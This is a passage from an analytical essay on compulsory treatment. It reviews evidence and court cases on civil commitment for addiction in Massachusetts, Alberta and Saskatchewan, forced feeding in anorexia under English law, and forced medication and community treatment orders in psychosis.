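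Data from Massachusetts have a similar problem. Under Section 35 of the state's civil commitment law, a relative, doctor or police officer can ask a judge to commit someone for up to 90 days if their substance use creates a likelihood of serious harm. In 2016 the state's health department linked its records and reported that people with a history of involuntary treatment were 2.2 times as likely to die of an opioid overdose as those who had only been treated voluntarily. This is a simple comparison of two groups that differed from the start, since families generally go to court when everything else has failed.

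Neither place has a study like the near-random comparison of doctors in Pittsburgh. So it's reasonable to believe that the benefits of civil commitment for addiction are unproven, but the Massachusetts ratio isn't a reliable measure of the harm it does.

### Lost tolerance and medication before release

Opioid overdose after leaving a locked ward is a danger we don't have to infer from these comparisons. People who use opioids regularly develop tolerance, meaning their bodies adapt and the same amount has less effect, including on breathing. Tolerance fades during weeks without the drug, but the person may still want it. If they leave the ward and take the amount they used to take every day, they can stop breathing.

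Detoxification can increase the risk of a fatal overdose. In a small English study published in 2003, John Strang and colleagues reported on 137 patients who had entered a hospital program to come off opioids. Three died of an overdose within four months, and all three were among the 37 who had completed the program and lost their tolerance. Three deaths are too few to estimate a risk from, but larger studies of released prisoners show a similar pattern. Elizabeth Merrall and colleagues pooled several of these in 2010 and found that drug-related deaths were three to eight times as frequent in the first two weeks after release as in the following ten weeks.

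Compulsory care seems to follow the same pattern. Scarpa and colleagues cite work by Anders Ledberg and Therese Reitan, who found that people leaving compulsory care in Sweden, especially young people, had the highest risk of death in the first two weeks. Comparing the same group at different times after discharge reduces the selection problem, because most patients who were very ill in the second week were still very ill in the tenth.

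Whether detention saves lives overall could depend on the death rate in the first two weeks after release. As a rough calculation, suppose 1,000 people each have a 2% chance of dying from an overdose in a year. Holding them all for 90 days, the Massachusetts maximum, prevents about five deaths during that time. In an ordinary two weeks outside, fewer than one of them would die. If the risk in the two weeks after release is eight times as high, about six die, and the extra deaths cancel the benefit. If it is only three times as high, detention still saves about three lives overall.

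Medication also helps most during that fortnight. Methadone and buprenorphine are long-acting opioids that reduce craving and withdrawal, and people who take them steadily keep much of their tolerance. John Marsden and colleagues followed more than 12,000 people with opioid dependence after release from English prisons. In the first month, those taking one of these medications when they left were 85% less likely to die of drug poisoning than those who weren't. Rhode Island began offering medication throughout its prison system in 2016. Traci Green and colleagues found that overdose deaths among people recently released fell from 26 in the first half of that year to nine in the first half of 2017.

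Neither study was a randomized trial, and prisoners who accept medication may be more careful in other ways. But the effects are large, and there is a clear biological reason to expect them. Starting the medication before release matters because someone who leaves with only a referral has to get through the most dangerous days before the first appointment. The benefit lasts only while people keep taking the medication, so even a program that can hold patients has to persuade them to continue. Peter Christopher and colleagues surveyed patients in a Massachusetts detoxification unit in 2018, and about a third of those who had ever been committed said they had relapsed on the day they were released. People stayed off opioids longer if they had taken medication after release, and if they felt the court hearing had been fair.

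### The Alberta and Saskatchewan laws

Two Canadian provinces have passed civil commitment laws for addiction, both called the Compassionate Intervention Act. Alberta's received royal assent on May 15, 2025, according to the Government of Alberta's *Providing life-saving treatment for substance abuse and addiction*. Saskatchewan's passed in May 2026. As of early December 2026, neither province has begun compulsory treatment under its Act.

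| | Alberta | Saskatchewan |
|---|---|---|
| Main criteria for adults | Likely to cause substantial harm to self or others within a reasonable time because of substance use or addiction | Severe substance use disorder, likely harm to self or others, and incapable of making treatment decisions |
| Who can start the process | Adult relatives, guardians, health professionals, police or peace officers | Police, a medical professional, or anyone who applies to a court |
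| Who orders treatment | A panel of a lawyer, a physician and a member of the public | A panel with legal, medical and community members |
| Length of orders | Up to 3 months in a secure center or 6 months in the community, renewable | Up to 6 weeks in hospital or 6 months outside it; a court can order up to a year in hospital |
| Planned start | Spring 2027 | Early 2027 |

Alberta has set up parts of its system. It appointed a first commissioner in 2025, and the minister was still advertising for commission members until September 25, 2026 (*Compassionate Intervention Commission*, 2026). The province will first use some beds in existing facilities, and it plans to open two new 150-bed centers in early 2030.

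On November 4 the government introduced Bill 39, which changes the Act before anyone has used it. The Government of Alberta's *Stronger protections for Albertans in care* (2026) describes the changes as better application and hearing processes, quicker access to information and more "clinical flexibility". According to *BILL 39* (2026), by Prairies Exposed, an anonymous blog hostile to the government, the bill as introduced would let a health professional ask a panel to authorize giving a patient a drug without consent, if the drug was medically necessary and likely to help. The Government of Alberta's *Fall sitting concludes and delivers for Albertans* (2026) lists the compassionate intervention changes among the legislation passed by December 3.

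Saskatchewan's minister for addictions, Lori Carr, had hoped to start involuntary addiction treatment in 2026. In October she delayed the start to early 2027 (Schick, 2026, *Sask. delays involuntary addiction treatment rollout to 2027*). The regulations weren't finished and the board that will decide cases didn't yet exist. The first patients will go to a secure psychiatric hospital in North Battleford.

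Both governments argue that voluntary treatment fails people who are too ill to ask for it. LawNow reports that 1,414 people died of drug poisoning in Alberta in 2024. In CTV News' *Sask passes measures for involuntary addictions treatment*, Carr says the Saskatchewan program "is not a jail" and will take no beds from voluntary patients. A parent who has watched a child overdose repeatedly will find it hard to accept that the state should wait until the child feels ready.

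This argument depends on incapacity, but only Saskatchewan makes incapacity a requirement. The Government of Alberta says it wants to help people who "have lost the capacity" to make life-saving decisions, yet its published criterion for adults is about harm. Alberta's law lets patients refuse most treatments, which makes it milder than the one the British Columbia court struck down. But a panel could still confine someone who fully understands their addiction and has decided against treatment.

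Saskatchewan's criterion is better, though a lot depends on how assessors apply it. The Government of Saskatchewan's question-and-answer document, *The Compassionate Intervention Act*, defines capacity as understanding the relevant information and appreciating the foreseeable consequences of a decision. But Carr told a legislative committee that a person must be unable to "understand or appreciate the need for treatment" (Legislative Assembly of Saskatchewan, *Standing Committee on Human Services*, 2026). Under her wording, merely disagreeing about the need for treatment might count as incapacity.

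Chouinard, Gibson and Fornssler, in *Saskatchewan's Involuntary Treatment Model for Severe Substance Use Disorder*, report that the province's medical association, its College of Physicians and Surgeons, and the Canadian Society of Addiction Medicine have called for caution and more investment in voluntary services. People in Saskatchewan can wait six weeks or more for a voluntary inpatient place. It is strange to conclude that someone won't accept treatment if nobody has been able to offer it to them promptly. Unlike the province's mental health law, the new Act doesn't put voluntary services first.

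Withdrawal can be fatal for people dependent on alcohol or on benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives, and Chouinard and colleagues also point out that the Act has no rules for how staff should manage it before admission. The Act doesn't require that physicians assess capacity, and it sets no timetable for reassessing it. Ministers reply that regulations will require medical professionals and that staff will reassess patients regularly. Critics in both provinces fear that people will hide their drug use from anyone who might report them. Nobody can know yet how common this will be, but it would put people who use alone in more danger.

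The timing of reassessment may matter most. Carr promised that involuntary treatment will end once a person regains capacity. If assessors take that seriously, many patients whose judgment was clouded by intoxication or withdrawal will have a right to leave within days or weeks, long before a six-week order expires, and they will have lost much of their tolerance. The province promises a plan for ongoing care, but the Act has no rules on discharge planning. For someone like Owen, the hospital would need to offer medication in the first days and have a prescriber ready to treat him after discharge, because he may be free to leave as soon as he regains capacity.

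## Eating disorders and treatment against refusal

A person with anorexia nervosa may refuse to eat enough for twenty years and give much the same reasons throughout, whereas Owen's wishes about heroin can reverse within a day. People with anorexia intensely fear gaining weight, and many come to regard the illness as part of who they are. *Addressing the false dichotomy between autonomy and preservation of life* (2025) puts their death rate at about five times that of other people of the same age. Many patients know this and can explain it accurately. Their refusal isn't ignorant or impulsive, so a soft paternalist who wants to override it has to say what else is wrong with it.

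### Pathological values

In the early 2000s the psychiatrist Jacinta Tan, working with Tony Hope and Anne Stewart, interviewed ten patients with anorexia aged 13 to 21. Most did well on the MacArthur capacity interview. But in longer conversations, some said that being thin mattered more to them than staying alive. Tan and her colleagues suggested that such a person may lack capacity because of "pathological values", values that come from a mental disorder. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa* summarizes other problems from this line of research. Some patients wanted to recover but couldn't bring themselves to choose recovery, and others chose it but couldn't act on the choice.

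Ten interviews can't show how common any of this is. Isis Elzakkers and colleagues later assessed 70 women who had been ill for 8.6 years on average. According to *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance*, clinicians judged that 46 of them had full capacity and 24 diminished capacity, and the MacArthur interview gave nearly the same totals.

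Doctors disagree about whether a patient's values should count when assessing capacity. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, gave a case description to 223 physicians who treat eating disorders. Only 23% of those in Japan, 32% in the UK and 35% in the United States thought that patients with anorexia lack capacity, and those who thought so put more weight on pathological values. But in an earlier survey of psychiatrists, *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72% agreed that a refusal of treatment is due to the illness and doesn't fully reflect what the patient wants. A doctor could consistently believe that a patient has capacity and that the refusal is due to the illness, since the capacity test doesn't depend on where a wish came from.

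Clinicians might call a value pathological when they merely disagree with it. Doctors let Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood and die for a belief that most doctors think is false. *The ability to value* uses the term "value neutrality" for the principle that clinicians may not decide which values are correct. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* describes a related charge that assessors reason circularly by presuming that patients lack capacity because they have anorexia.

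Tan's team could reply that a value is pathological because of its source, not its content. Thinness came to matter this much when the patient fell ill, and it usually matters less after recovery. This reply works much better for someone who became ill at 25, and whose friends remember what she used to care about, than for someone who became ill at ten and has no earlier adult values to go back to. Many respectable values also have odd sources, such as a bereavement or a religious conversion.

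A better reply starts from conflicts among the patient's own values. *The ability to value* points out that many patients prize being thin and also don't want to die. Most people facing a hard decision have conflicting values, but they can usually let each one influence what they decide. If a woman says she wants to live and travel, but those wishes never affect what she does about food, an assessor can see that something has gone wrong without ranking her values for her.

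An English judge reasoned this way in 2020 about a 28-year-old woman known as AB, who didn't want to die. The judge accepted that she had sound reasons, from experience, for refusing to be force-fed, but found that fear overwhelmed her thinking about gaining weight. The judge treated her wish to live as the clearest sign of this. *Anorexia*, a table of court decisions, summarizes the case (Butler-Cole, Wenban-Smith and Kohn, 2024).

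That argument is persuasive for AB, but assessors could easily misuse it. If wanting to live shows that a patient can't weigh the decision, and wanting to die shows that she is ill, no answer she gives could show that she has capacity. The argument also fails for a patient who has thought about it and sincerely values thinness most, without conflicting wishes. An assessor who overrides that patient is judging her values and ought to admit it.

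### What starvation does to judgment

Starvation changes how people think, even people who have never had an eating disorder. During the Second World War, Ancel Keys and colleagues at the University of Minnesota underfed 36 healthy male volunteers for about six months. The men became depressed and irritable, thought about food constantly, and lost interest in their friends and in public affairs. Their scores on tests of intellectual ability hardly changed. This resembles what Tan found in patients who reasoned well from a very narrow set of concerns, and suggests that hunger itself causes some of the narrowing. The men mostly recovered once they could eat freely, though it took months.

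The brain also changes physically in anorexia. In 2022 Esther Walton and colleagues compared brain scans of 685 women and girls with anorexia and 963 healthy women and girls. The brain's outer layer was much thinner in underweight patients than in the healthy group, but the difference was smaller in patients who had regained some weight. Nobody knows how much this thinning affects decisions.

Patients can lose and regain capacity as their physical state changes. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* reports that in severe anorexia, competence can change early in starvation, and that young people who don't want to die may not believe death is close.

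This supports a limited period of treatment against a patient's will. Starvation impairs thinking, as a fever or heavy sedation does, and treatment can reverse this. A soft paternalist could feed a starving patient until she can think more clearly, then ask her again whether she wants treatment. Months of force are a lot to impose for that purpose, but she could not be asked again if she died.

The argument that compulsory refeeding restores judgment impaired by starvation gets weaker each time doctors use it. If a patient regains enough weight to think clearly and still refuses to continue, starvation no longer explains her refusal. Doctors would then have to argue that her values are pathological, meaning that they come from the illness, or accept hard paternalism, which overrides a competent choice for the person's own good. And if she has regained weight under compulsion and lost it again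 six times, there is less reason to expect a seventh attempt to restore her judgment for long.

### Comparing involuntary and voluntary patients

No randomized trial has tested involuntary treatment for eating disorders. *Compulsory treatments in eating disorders* (Atti, Mastellari and colleagues, 2020) pooled nine retrospective studies of 242 involuntary and 738 voluntary patients, most of whom had anorexia. The involuntary patients were slightly thinner on admission and stayed about three weeks longer, but both groups left hospital at similar weights.

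In most of the studies, involuntary patients also had more previous admissions and were more likely to be depressed or to have harmed themselves before they were admitted. In their systematic review of involuntary treatment, Clausen and Jones (2014) concluded that staff were probably responding to a patient's whole situation and not just to the severity of the eating disorder. The fact that these sicker patients reached a similar weight to voluntary patients by discharge does not necessarily show that force works. Hospitals decide when to discharge people partly by their weight, so staff may simply have kept both groups until they reached a similar point. In four of the six studies that reported discharge weight, the average patient was still underweight.

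Evidence linking detention to later deaths is weak. In 1999 Rosalind Ramsay and colleagues compared 81 patients detained by a London hospital with 81 treated there voluntarily. Nearly six years after admission, ten of the 79 detained patients they could trace had died, compared with two of 78 voluntary patients. More of the detained patients had a history of self-harm (59% against 33%), so the study doesn't show that detention caused the difference in deaths. When Anne Ward and colleagues followed up the same patients after about 20 years, the two groups' death rates no longer differed significantly.

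Atti and colleagues report no difference in mortality between 167 involuntary and 163 voluntary patients across three studies. But they appear to have counted the London patients twice, once from each follow-up, and the only other study had 11 patients, so their pooled result adds almost nothing to the London data. They conclude that forced treatment is "a conceivable option", which is about as much as these studies can support.

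Some patients later agree that they needed treatment. Angela Guarda and colleagues interviewed 139 patients with eating disorders in 2007, and nearly half of those who had denied needing hospital admission changed their minds within two weeks. In 2010 Tan and colleagues reported interviews with 29 young women with anorexia, who mostly accepted that force can be right when it saves a life. How coerced they had felt depended more on their relationships with parents and staff than on how much freedom they had lost. These findings have the same weaknesses as Stone's "thank you" theory, and two weeks is very early to ask. Even so, a change of mind means more here than it would after a night of drinking, because the patients had often held the earlier view for years.

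The benefits of a short rescue can be lost if no suitable care follows. *Feeding under sedation for anorexia nervosa* (White, 2025) describes LV, a 20-year-old woman who was days or weeks from death when a judge authorized doctors to feed her under sedation in intensive care. She woke after nearly seven weeks, having gained weight faster than expected. By mid-June, about ten weeks after leaving intensive care, she had lost most of that weight. She wanted to go to a specialist eating disorder unit, but it would take her only if her eating improved, which was unlikely without the unit's help. The judge called this "a dismal state of affairs". LV would probably have died without the sedation, but doctors had nowhere to send her afterwards.

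### What has decided the English cases

The Court of Protection makes decisions for people in England and Wales who lack capacity. In its published judgments so far, it has not found that a patient with anorexia had capacity to refuse nutrition. So these cases usually depend on the patient's best interests, which include her wishes and feelings.

*A Local Authority v E & Others* (39 Essex Chambers, 2012) summarizes the best-known order for treatment. E was 32 and had once studied to be a doctor. Her doctors and parents had agreed to let her die in comfort, and she had signed a document refusing tube feeding, with a lawyer's advice. The judge, Peter Jackson, held that the document was invalid because nobody had fully assessed her capacity when she signed it, and doctors had detained her that day. He also found that she could not now weigh the decision, because her need to avoid gaining weight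 had become "the card that trumps all others". He ordered feeding, by force if necessary. The expert put her chance of recovery at 20%, but the treatment differed from anything E had been offered before, and the authorities had promised to pay for it. Butler-Cole and colleagues quote Jackson as saying that he would have decided differently without that promise.

Four years later the same judge declined to order treatment for W, a 28-year-old woman who had been ill for 20 years and had spent about ten of them in hospital. She didn't want to die, and she hoped to go back to education. No doctor was willing to feed her under sedation, and her own doctors saw no point in keeping her in hospital. The judge called discharge with support at home the "least worst option". W had asked for a few more weeks in hospital, so the court was not deferring to her choice. She also wanted to be able to return,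 and the judge explained that the health board was saying "not now" rather than "not ever".

Two decisions from the summer of 2025 are harder to reconcile. On June 24, McKendrick (2025), in *Leeds and York Partnership NHS Foundation Trust v FF & Anor*, ended the use and threat of force in treating a woman with anorexia who had been ill since her teens. Up to eight staff had restrained her at times, and she compared the forced feeding to rape. McKendrick accepted that force had kept her alive, but found it futile as a treatment for anorexia and highly burdensome. Her father, her clinicians, an independent psychiatrist and her court-appointed representative all agreed. Staff would keep offering her food and care, so the decision was closer to autonomy support than to leaving her alone.

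But FF was frightened of the change. In a diary entry from two days earlier, which the judge quotes, she wrote that she wanted to remain under detention and didn't want the choice. If someone feels unbearable guilt whenever she chooses to eat, an order that takes the choice away may also relieve some of the guilt. McKendrick was clear that FF wanted both to stay alive and to stop the feeding, but the diary suggests that a right to refuse can feel like a burden.

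Five weeks later, a different judge gave that as a reason for lifting an order that stopped anyone from feeding a patient by force or treating her against her wishes (Arbuthnot, 2025, *Patricia's Father & Ors v Patricia*). Patricia, who was 25 and had been ill since about the age of ten, had won the order in 2023. The first judge hoped she would do better if she was in control. By 2025 she was close to death, and no specialist unit would take her while the order stood, so her family asked the court to lift it. Patricia wanted to live, but the order meant she had to agree to treatment, which she couldn't do because of her illness, and Arbuthnot called this an "impossible burden".

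Patricia fiercely opposed the change and said that force feeding was torture. The doctors who knew her best doubted that it would work. Arbuthnot thought the harms and benefits "nearly equal", and decided in favour of trying to save her life. The main difference from FF's case seems to be that Patricia had already lived under a ban on force for nearly two years and had become much more ill. McKendrick could still hope that FF would manage without force, although she had deteriorated quickly after earlier discharges.

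Patricia's case came back to court in 2026. A hospital had detained her under the Mental Health Act, and on July 1 staff began giving her all her nutrition by tube, using restraint and sedation, although she was still willing to eat and drink. She asked the Court of Protection to stop it. On July 23, Peel (2026) ruled in *Re Patricia (MHA 1983 and s28 MCA 2005)* that the court had no power to do so. The clinician in charge decides how to treat a detained patient's mental disorder, and the Mental Capacity Act does not let the court overrule that decision. Peel didn't rule on whether the feeding was good for her. She could still ask another court to review whether it was lawful or bring a human rights claim.

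About two weeks later another judge, Theis, heard a case in which the opposite was proposed. CG, 36, was at immediate risk of death, and her NHS trust wanted approval not to detain or force-feed her. According to Mills & Reeve's *Anorexia, capacity and treatment* (2026), her clinicians, an independent expert and her family all agreed that more coercion could seriously harm her and might hasten her death. Theis let the trust withdraw its application because there was nothing left to dispute. Hill Dickinson's *Court of Protection considers interaction between Mental Health Act and Mental Capacity* (2026) lists ten questions that the court endorsed for trusts in this position. A trust would be well advised to go to court if, for example, the patient objects to the plan, clinicians disagree about it or the decision is finely balanced.

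Under the two rulings, a trust planning to withhold force may still need a judge's approval, while a detained patient who objects to force can't ask the Court of Protection to decide whether it is in her best interests. I am not sure there is a good moral reason for this difference. Letting someone die is irreversible, which justifies extra scrutiny, but restraining someone every day for months is serious enough to justify it too.

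### The dispute over "terminal anorexia"

Some clinicians want a formal way to recognize when further treatment for anorexia is unlikely to help. *Terminal anorexia nervosa* (Gaudiani, Bogetz and Yager, 2022) described three patients who had died and proposed four criteria for calling the illness terminal. The patient must have anorexia, be older (over 30, for example), and have taken part in high-quality care. The fourth criterion is that the patient has decision-making capacity and consistently holds that more treatment would be futile, while knowing that she will die without it. Gaudiani and colleagues wanted such patients to have access to hospice care and, where legal, medical assistance in dying. Several American states allow this assistance only for people with a terminal illness, so calling anorexia terminal could affect whether a patient qualifies.

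*Terminal anorexia nervosa is a dangerous term* replied within months that nobody can define the condition. It objected to the label and to assisted dying, but accepted palliative care for a minority of adults whom expert treatment hasn't helped. *Inaccessibility of care and inequitable conceptions of suffering* found a contradiction in the proposal. Gaudiani and colleagues argue that anorexia can be terminal because malnutrition eventually kills, but they don't require a patient to be dangerously malnourished to qualify. Doctors predict death from cancer based on the state of the disease, whereas under their criteria the prediction depends largely on the patient's decision to stop treatment, and she could change her mind.

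Capacity is the other main point of dispute. *First, do no harm* objects that the proposal overlooks what malnutrition does to the brain, and warns that patients can recite the risks of refusing treatment without appreciating them. The proposal's defenders answered with Elzakkers's figures, in which about two thirds of patients had full capacity. The figures are a fair answer to the claim that anorexia always removes capacity, but they don't show that the patients who ask to die have it, and those patients are probably more ill than average.

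Late recovery is the strongest evidence against the label. Kamryn Eddy and colleagues followed women in the Boston area who had sought treatment for anorexia or bulimia. Among those with anorexia, 31% had recovered nine years after joining the study, and 63% had recovered by about 22 years. Around half of those still ill at nine years recovered later. Someone who fell ill at 15 could easily turn 30 during that period, so age and a long illness are poor grounds for giving up hope.

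Not all of these women had failed repeated treatment in specialist units, though, and the researchers couldn't reach everyone after two decades. Patients who meet Gaudiani's criteria presumably recover less often. But nobody has shown how to tell which of them will recover, and a doctor who calls a patient terminal may discourage her from trying. *'Terminal anorexia'* notes that defenders of the proposal have acknowledged it still needs a precise definition.

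The label also seems unnecessary for much of what it was meant to achieve. A patient with capacity can ask for comfort instead of cure, and doctors can decide that more force would harm a patient, as CG's did, without predicting that she will never recover. The label matters most for assisted dying, where a mistaken prediction can't be corrected. Poor access to care also makes mistakes more likely. *Addressing the false dichotomy between autonomy and preservation of life* attributes most deaths from anorexia to late recognition, fragmented care and limited access to treatment that works. A patient who has spent years waiting for a bed instead of being treated may reasonably conclude that treatment is hopeless.

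### Bulimia and binge-eating disorder

Doctors rarely need to consider force for the other common eating disorders. People with bulimia nervosa binge and then try to undo the effects, while people with binge-eating disorder binge without regularly doing so. Most are not starving, and they are usually ashamed of the binges and want them to stop. They may avoid treatment out of embarrassment, but they seldom defend the illness as something they value. Atti and colleagues report that guidelines recommend outpatient care for most people with eating disorders, with occasional hospital stays for bulimia.

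Some people with bulimia are, however, treated against their will. In the largest study in the pooled analysis, from the United States, roughly a quarter of the involuntary patients had bulimia. The illness can cause dangerous changes in the body's salts, and a patient may refuse treatment for those changes.

Butler-Cole and colleagues report that in 2022 the court upheld the right of Q, a 50-year-old woman with bulimia, to refuse treatment for dangerously low potassium. It also upheld a written refusal she had made in advance. The court's expert thought she lacked capacity and spoke repeatedly of her "inability to recognise the value of life". The judge, Hayden, stressed the difference between an unwise decision and one made without capacity, and found that Q could make this decision herself.

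## Psychosis, forced medication and agreements made in advance

Anorexia can change what a person values, whereas psychosis more often changes what they think is happening. Nadia, a hypothetical teacher with bipolar disorder, has had three manic episodes with delusions. In the latest, she believes her head teacher is having her watched and the hospital wants to drug her until she confesses to something. She refuses the tablets, which would be sensible if her beliefs were true.

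### How delusions affect capacity

Nadia lacks only appreciation, like the woman with gangrene who thought the hospital had confused her with another patient. She can explain what an antipsychotic drug does and agrees that people who are psychotic should probably take one, but she doesn't accept that she is psychotic. Explaining again seldom helps, because she takes the explanation as part of the plot.

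Psychiatrists call this a lack of insight. In 1990 the psychiatrist Anthony David divided insight into recognizing that one is mentally ill, recognizing experiences such as voices as symptoms, and accepting treatment. Gareth Owen and colleagues found in a 2009 London study that insight was the best indicator of whether patients with psychosis or mania had capacity. But counting acceptance of treatment as part of insight makes this finding partly circular. Someone who refuses tablets because the last ones made them gain weight may still know that they are ill.

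A delusion takes away capacity only if it affects the decision in question. In 1993 an English court heard the case of C, a patient with paranoid schizophrenia in a high-security hospital, who had a delusion of an international career in medicine. He had gangrene in one foot and refused an amputation, although a surgeon put his chance of surviving without it at 15%. The judge found that C understood what the doctors had told him, believed it and had made a clear choice. The surgeons could not operate without his consent, and he survived.

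Capacity often returns with treatment, because antipsychotics tend to loosen a patient's conviction in a delusion. Owen's team followed patients who lacked capacity when they entered a psychiatric hospital, and more than a third had regained it about a month later. A soft paternalist would see this as a good reason to treat Nadia now and let her decide once she can. But most of the patients still couldn't decide after a month, so it may be a long time before Nadia can.

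### Early treatment and the costs of force

Antipsychotics prevent many relapses. In 2012 Stefan Leucht and colleagues pooled 65 trials in people with schizophrenia and found that 27% of those who stayed on medication relapsed within a year, against 64% of those who switched to a placebo. Stopping suddenly may have caused some of the relapses in the placebo group. In RADAR, an English trial, Joanna Moncrieff and colleagues had patients reduce their medication gradually under supervision. Over two years, 25% of these patients had a relapse serious enough for hospital, compared with 13% of those who stayed on their usual treatment, and the patients who reduced their medication functioned no better socially. Cutting down is therefore a real risk, but one a patient can reasonably choose to take.

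Leaving psychosis untreated may also do lasting harm. El Helou, Hein and colleagues (2025), in *First Episode Psychosis in Patients Aged 18 to 30 Admitted Involuntarily*, studied 123 young adults admitted involuntarily to a Brussels hospital. Just under half were functioning well when they left. Patients with symptoms for at least four weeks before admission had about 2.5 times the odds of functioning poorly at discharge (confidence interval 1.03 to 6.24). The researchers chose the four-week cutoff because it best separated good from bad outcomes in these same patients, which tends to exaggerate a result. An illness that develops slowly may also be easier to miss and harder to treat, so the illness itself, rather than the delay, could explain the worse outcomes.

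A Scandinavian project called TIPS provides better evidence. In one part of Norway, it publicised the early signs of psychosis and set up teams that people could call. Ten years later, 31% of patients from that area had recovered, compared with 15% from areas without the campaign. This is a good argument for reaching people early. But TIPS mostly worked by persuading people to come forward, so it doesn't show that forced treatment would have the same benefit.

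Forced medication causes problems that willing treatment doesn't. Antipsychotics can cause weight gain, sedation and movement problems, and a patient forced to take them hasn't accepted those risks. Staff may have to hold the patient down for an injection. Some injections last for weeks, so the drug can still be acting after the patient has regained the capacity to refuse it. If Nadia thinks the hospital is drugging her to break her will, being held down and injected will seem to her to confirm it.

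Hofstad, Nyttingnes and colleagues (2023), in *Long term outcomes and causal modelling*, point out that there are no randomized trials of compulsory hospitalization, and that many patients experience compulsion as harmful. The share of people hospitalized by force is more than three times as high in some parts of Norway as in others. Hofstad and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which people with severe mental illness did no worse in areas that used little compulsion. But areas can differ in other ways, so they plan to use differences in local practice much as the Pittsburgh researchers used differences between doctors.

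### Compulsory treatment outside hospital

Researchers have run randomized trials of a milder form of compulsion, the community treatment order. This lets a patient live at home on condition that they keep in touch with a clinical team and, usually, take medication. Staff can't forcibly inject patients at home, but in England they can recall them to hospital. More than 70 jurisdictions have introduced such orders, according to *Community treatment orders* (Burns and Molodynski, 2014). They are also becoming more common. The number of people on community orders in Scotland rose from 571 in 2007 to 1,243 in 2020, according to *Temporal patterns and individual characteristics of compulsory treatment orders for mental disorders* (Schölin, Borschmann and Chopra, 2024).

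In the North Carolina trial, published in 1999, 264 patients were about to leave hospital under a court order. The researchers randomly chose about half to be released from the order, and everyone got a case manager. If patients still under an order repeatedly missed treatment, a sheriff's officer could bring them to the clinic, where staff would try to persuade them to accept it. Over the next year, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they went back to hospital.

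Patients whose orders lasted at least six months had 57% fewer admissions than the comparison group, but the length of the orders wasn't randomized. Kisely, Bull and Gill (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effect of community treatment orders*, warn that clinicians may have extended the orders that seemed to be working. On the other hand, longer orders tended to go to patients with less insight and a worse record of taking medication, who would be expected to do badly. The result is worth following up.

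In the smaller New York trial, reported in *Assessing the New York City Involuntary Outpatient Commitment Pilot Program* (Steadman, Gounis and colleagues, 2001), 142 patients received an improved package of services, and 78 of them were also under a court order. Within 11 months, 51% of those with an order and 42% of the others had returned to hospital, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial had a serious flaw because the police never set up the promised procedure for bringing in patients who broke an order, so it mostly tested orders without enforcement. The program also excluded people with a history of violence.

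The largest trial was OCTET, in England. Burns and his team randomly assigned 333 patients with psychosis to a community order or to a short period of leave from detention, usually followed by discharge. The law didn't let them assign anyone straight to voluntary care. The median time under compulsion in the community was 183 days in the first group and eight days in the second. The two groups saw clinicians equally often, and within a year 36% of each had been readmitted. Burns and Molodynski concluded that psychiatrists should stop making new orders outside research until someone shows that they work.

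Cochrane's *Compulsory community and involuntary outpatient treatment for people with severe mental disorders* pooled the three trials, with 749 people in all. The risk of readmission under an order was 0.98 times the risk without one (confidence interval 0.82 to 1.16). If that small difference were real, it would take 142 orders to prevent one readmission. One encouraging result came from North Carolina, where patients under orders were half as likely to become victims of crime. The review could not establish whether this came from the compulsion or from more intensive treatment.

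Larger reviews that include non-randomized studies reach similar conclusions when the studies have a comparison group. *Compulsory community treatment to reduce readmission to hospital* (Barnett, Matthews and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 41 studies. Patients had far fewer readmissions after a community treatment order began than before it. But doctors tend to impose orders after an unusually bad period, and most people improve after such a period anyway. Studies that compared patients on orders with similar patients without one found no significant effect on readmission, time in hospital or adherence to treatment.

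The most recent meta-analysis, by Kisely and colleagues, covers violence and crime instead of readmission. It combined 11 studies and found no significant effect on either. For serious crime, the odds were almost identical with and without an order (odds ratio 1.01), but the confidence interval was 0.52 to 1.97, so a large effect in either direction remains possible.

### Whether the trials tested the right patients

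In *OCTET does not demonstrate a lack of effectiveness for community treatment orders* (2014), the psychiatrist David Curtis says he thinks the OCTET trial couldn't have found a benefit from these orders even if there was one. He describes a patient who accepts injections while detained, stops as soon as the law allows, and becomes dangerous when ill. He argues that no responsible psychiatrist would let chance decide whether that patient got an order, so the patients who entered the trial must have been people whose doctors thought they could manage without one. He also suspects that psychiatrists who believed in the orders stayed out of the trial, and that those who took part enforced them half-heartedly.

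Burns and Molodynski had asked teams to refer every patient they were planning to put on an order. They say the patients closely resembled those on orders elsewhere, with many past detentions. A 36% readmission rate doesn't suggest an easy group either. Clinicians were also at least using their power to recall patients to hospital. *Recall of patients on community treatment orders over three years* (Rugkåsa, Yeeles and colleagues, 2016) followed 198 patients from the trial and found that 40% had been recalled.

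But more than a fifth of OCTET's patients didn't get the treatment they were assigned, including 40 who were meant to have leave but were put on an order. That would make any real effect look smaller. When the researchers left these patients out, 35% of those on orders and 39% of the others returned to hospital, which still wasn't a significant difference.

Both sides could be partly right. Staff in the New York program believed the court order was crucial for perhaps 5% to 10% of patients. If an order kept one patient in 20 out of hospital, OCTET's readmission rate would have fallen from 36% to 31%. The trial was too small to detect that difference, since its results are compatible with anything from about a quarter fewer readmissions to a third more. The trials are therefore strong evidence against using these orders routinely, but weak evidence about the patient Curtis describes. The case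 for keeping the orders for such patients still requires evidence that doctors can identify them.

*Factors influencing the outcomes of Community Treatment Orders* (Bull, Sara and colleagues, 2026) doesn't show that these orders help people with schizophrenia and similar psychoses, although it concludes that they do. The study compared 5,506 people who left hospital on an order in New South Wales with 9,761 who left without one. Orders made no significant difference to readmissions overall, and people on orders had more psychiatric readmissions. Among people on orders, those with schizophrenia and similar psychoses had a third lower odds of readmission (odds ratio 0.67), but that figure compares them with people who had other diagnoses, not with people who had the same diagnosis and no order. People with these psychoses also had lower odds of readmission in the whole sample, with or without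 orders (0.72), so the diagnosis could explain nearly all of the supposed benefit.

Orders may change what services provide more than they change what patients do. Barnett and colleagues found that people on orders used more community care. Schölin and colleagues describe Scottish patients and relatives who felt they wouldn't get support without an order. They also report that many patients feel coerced by an order but prefer it to being forced into hospital. In New York, both groups had fewer hospital stays than in the year before the program, and Steadman and colleagues thought the better services had helped. If that's how orders work, a health system could offer the same care without compulsion to people who want it.

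### Crisis plans and advance directives

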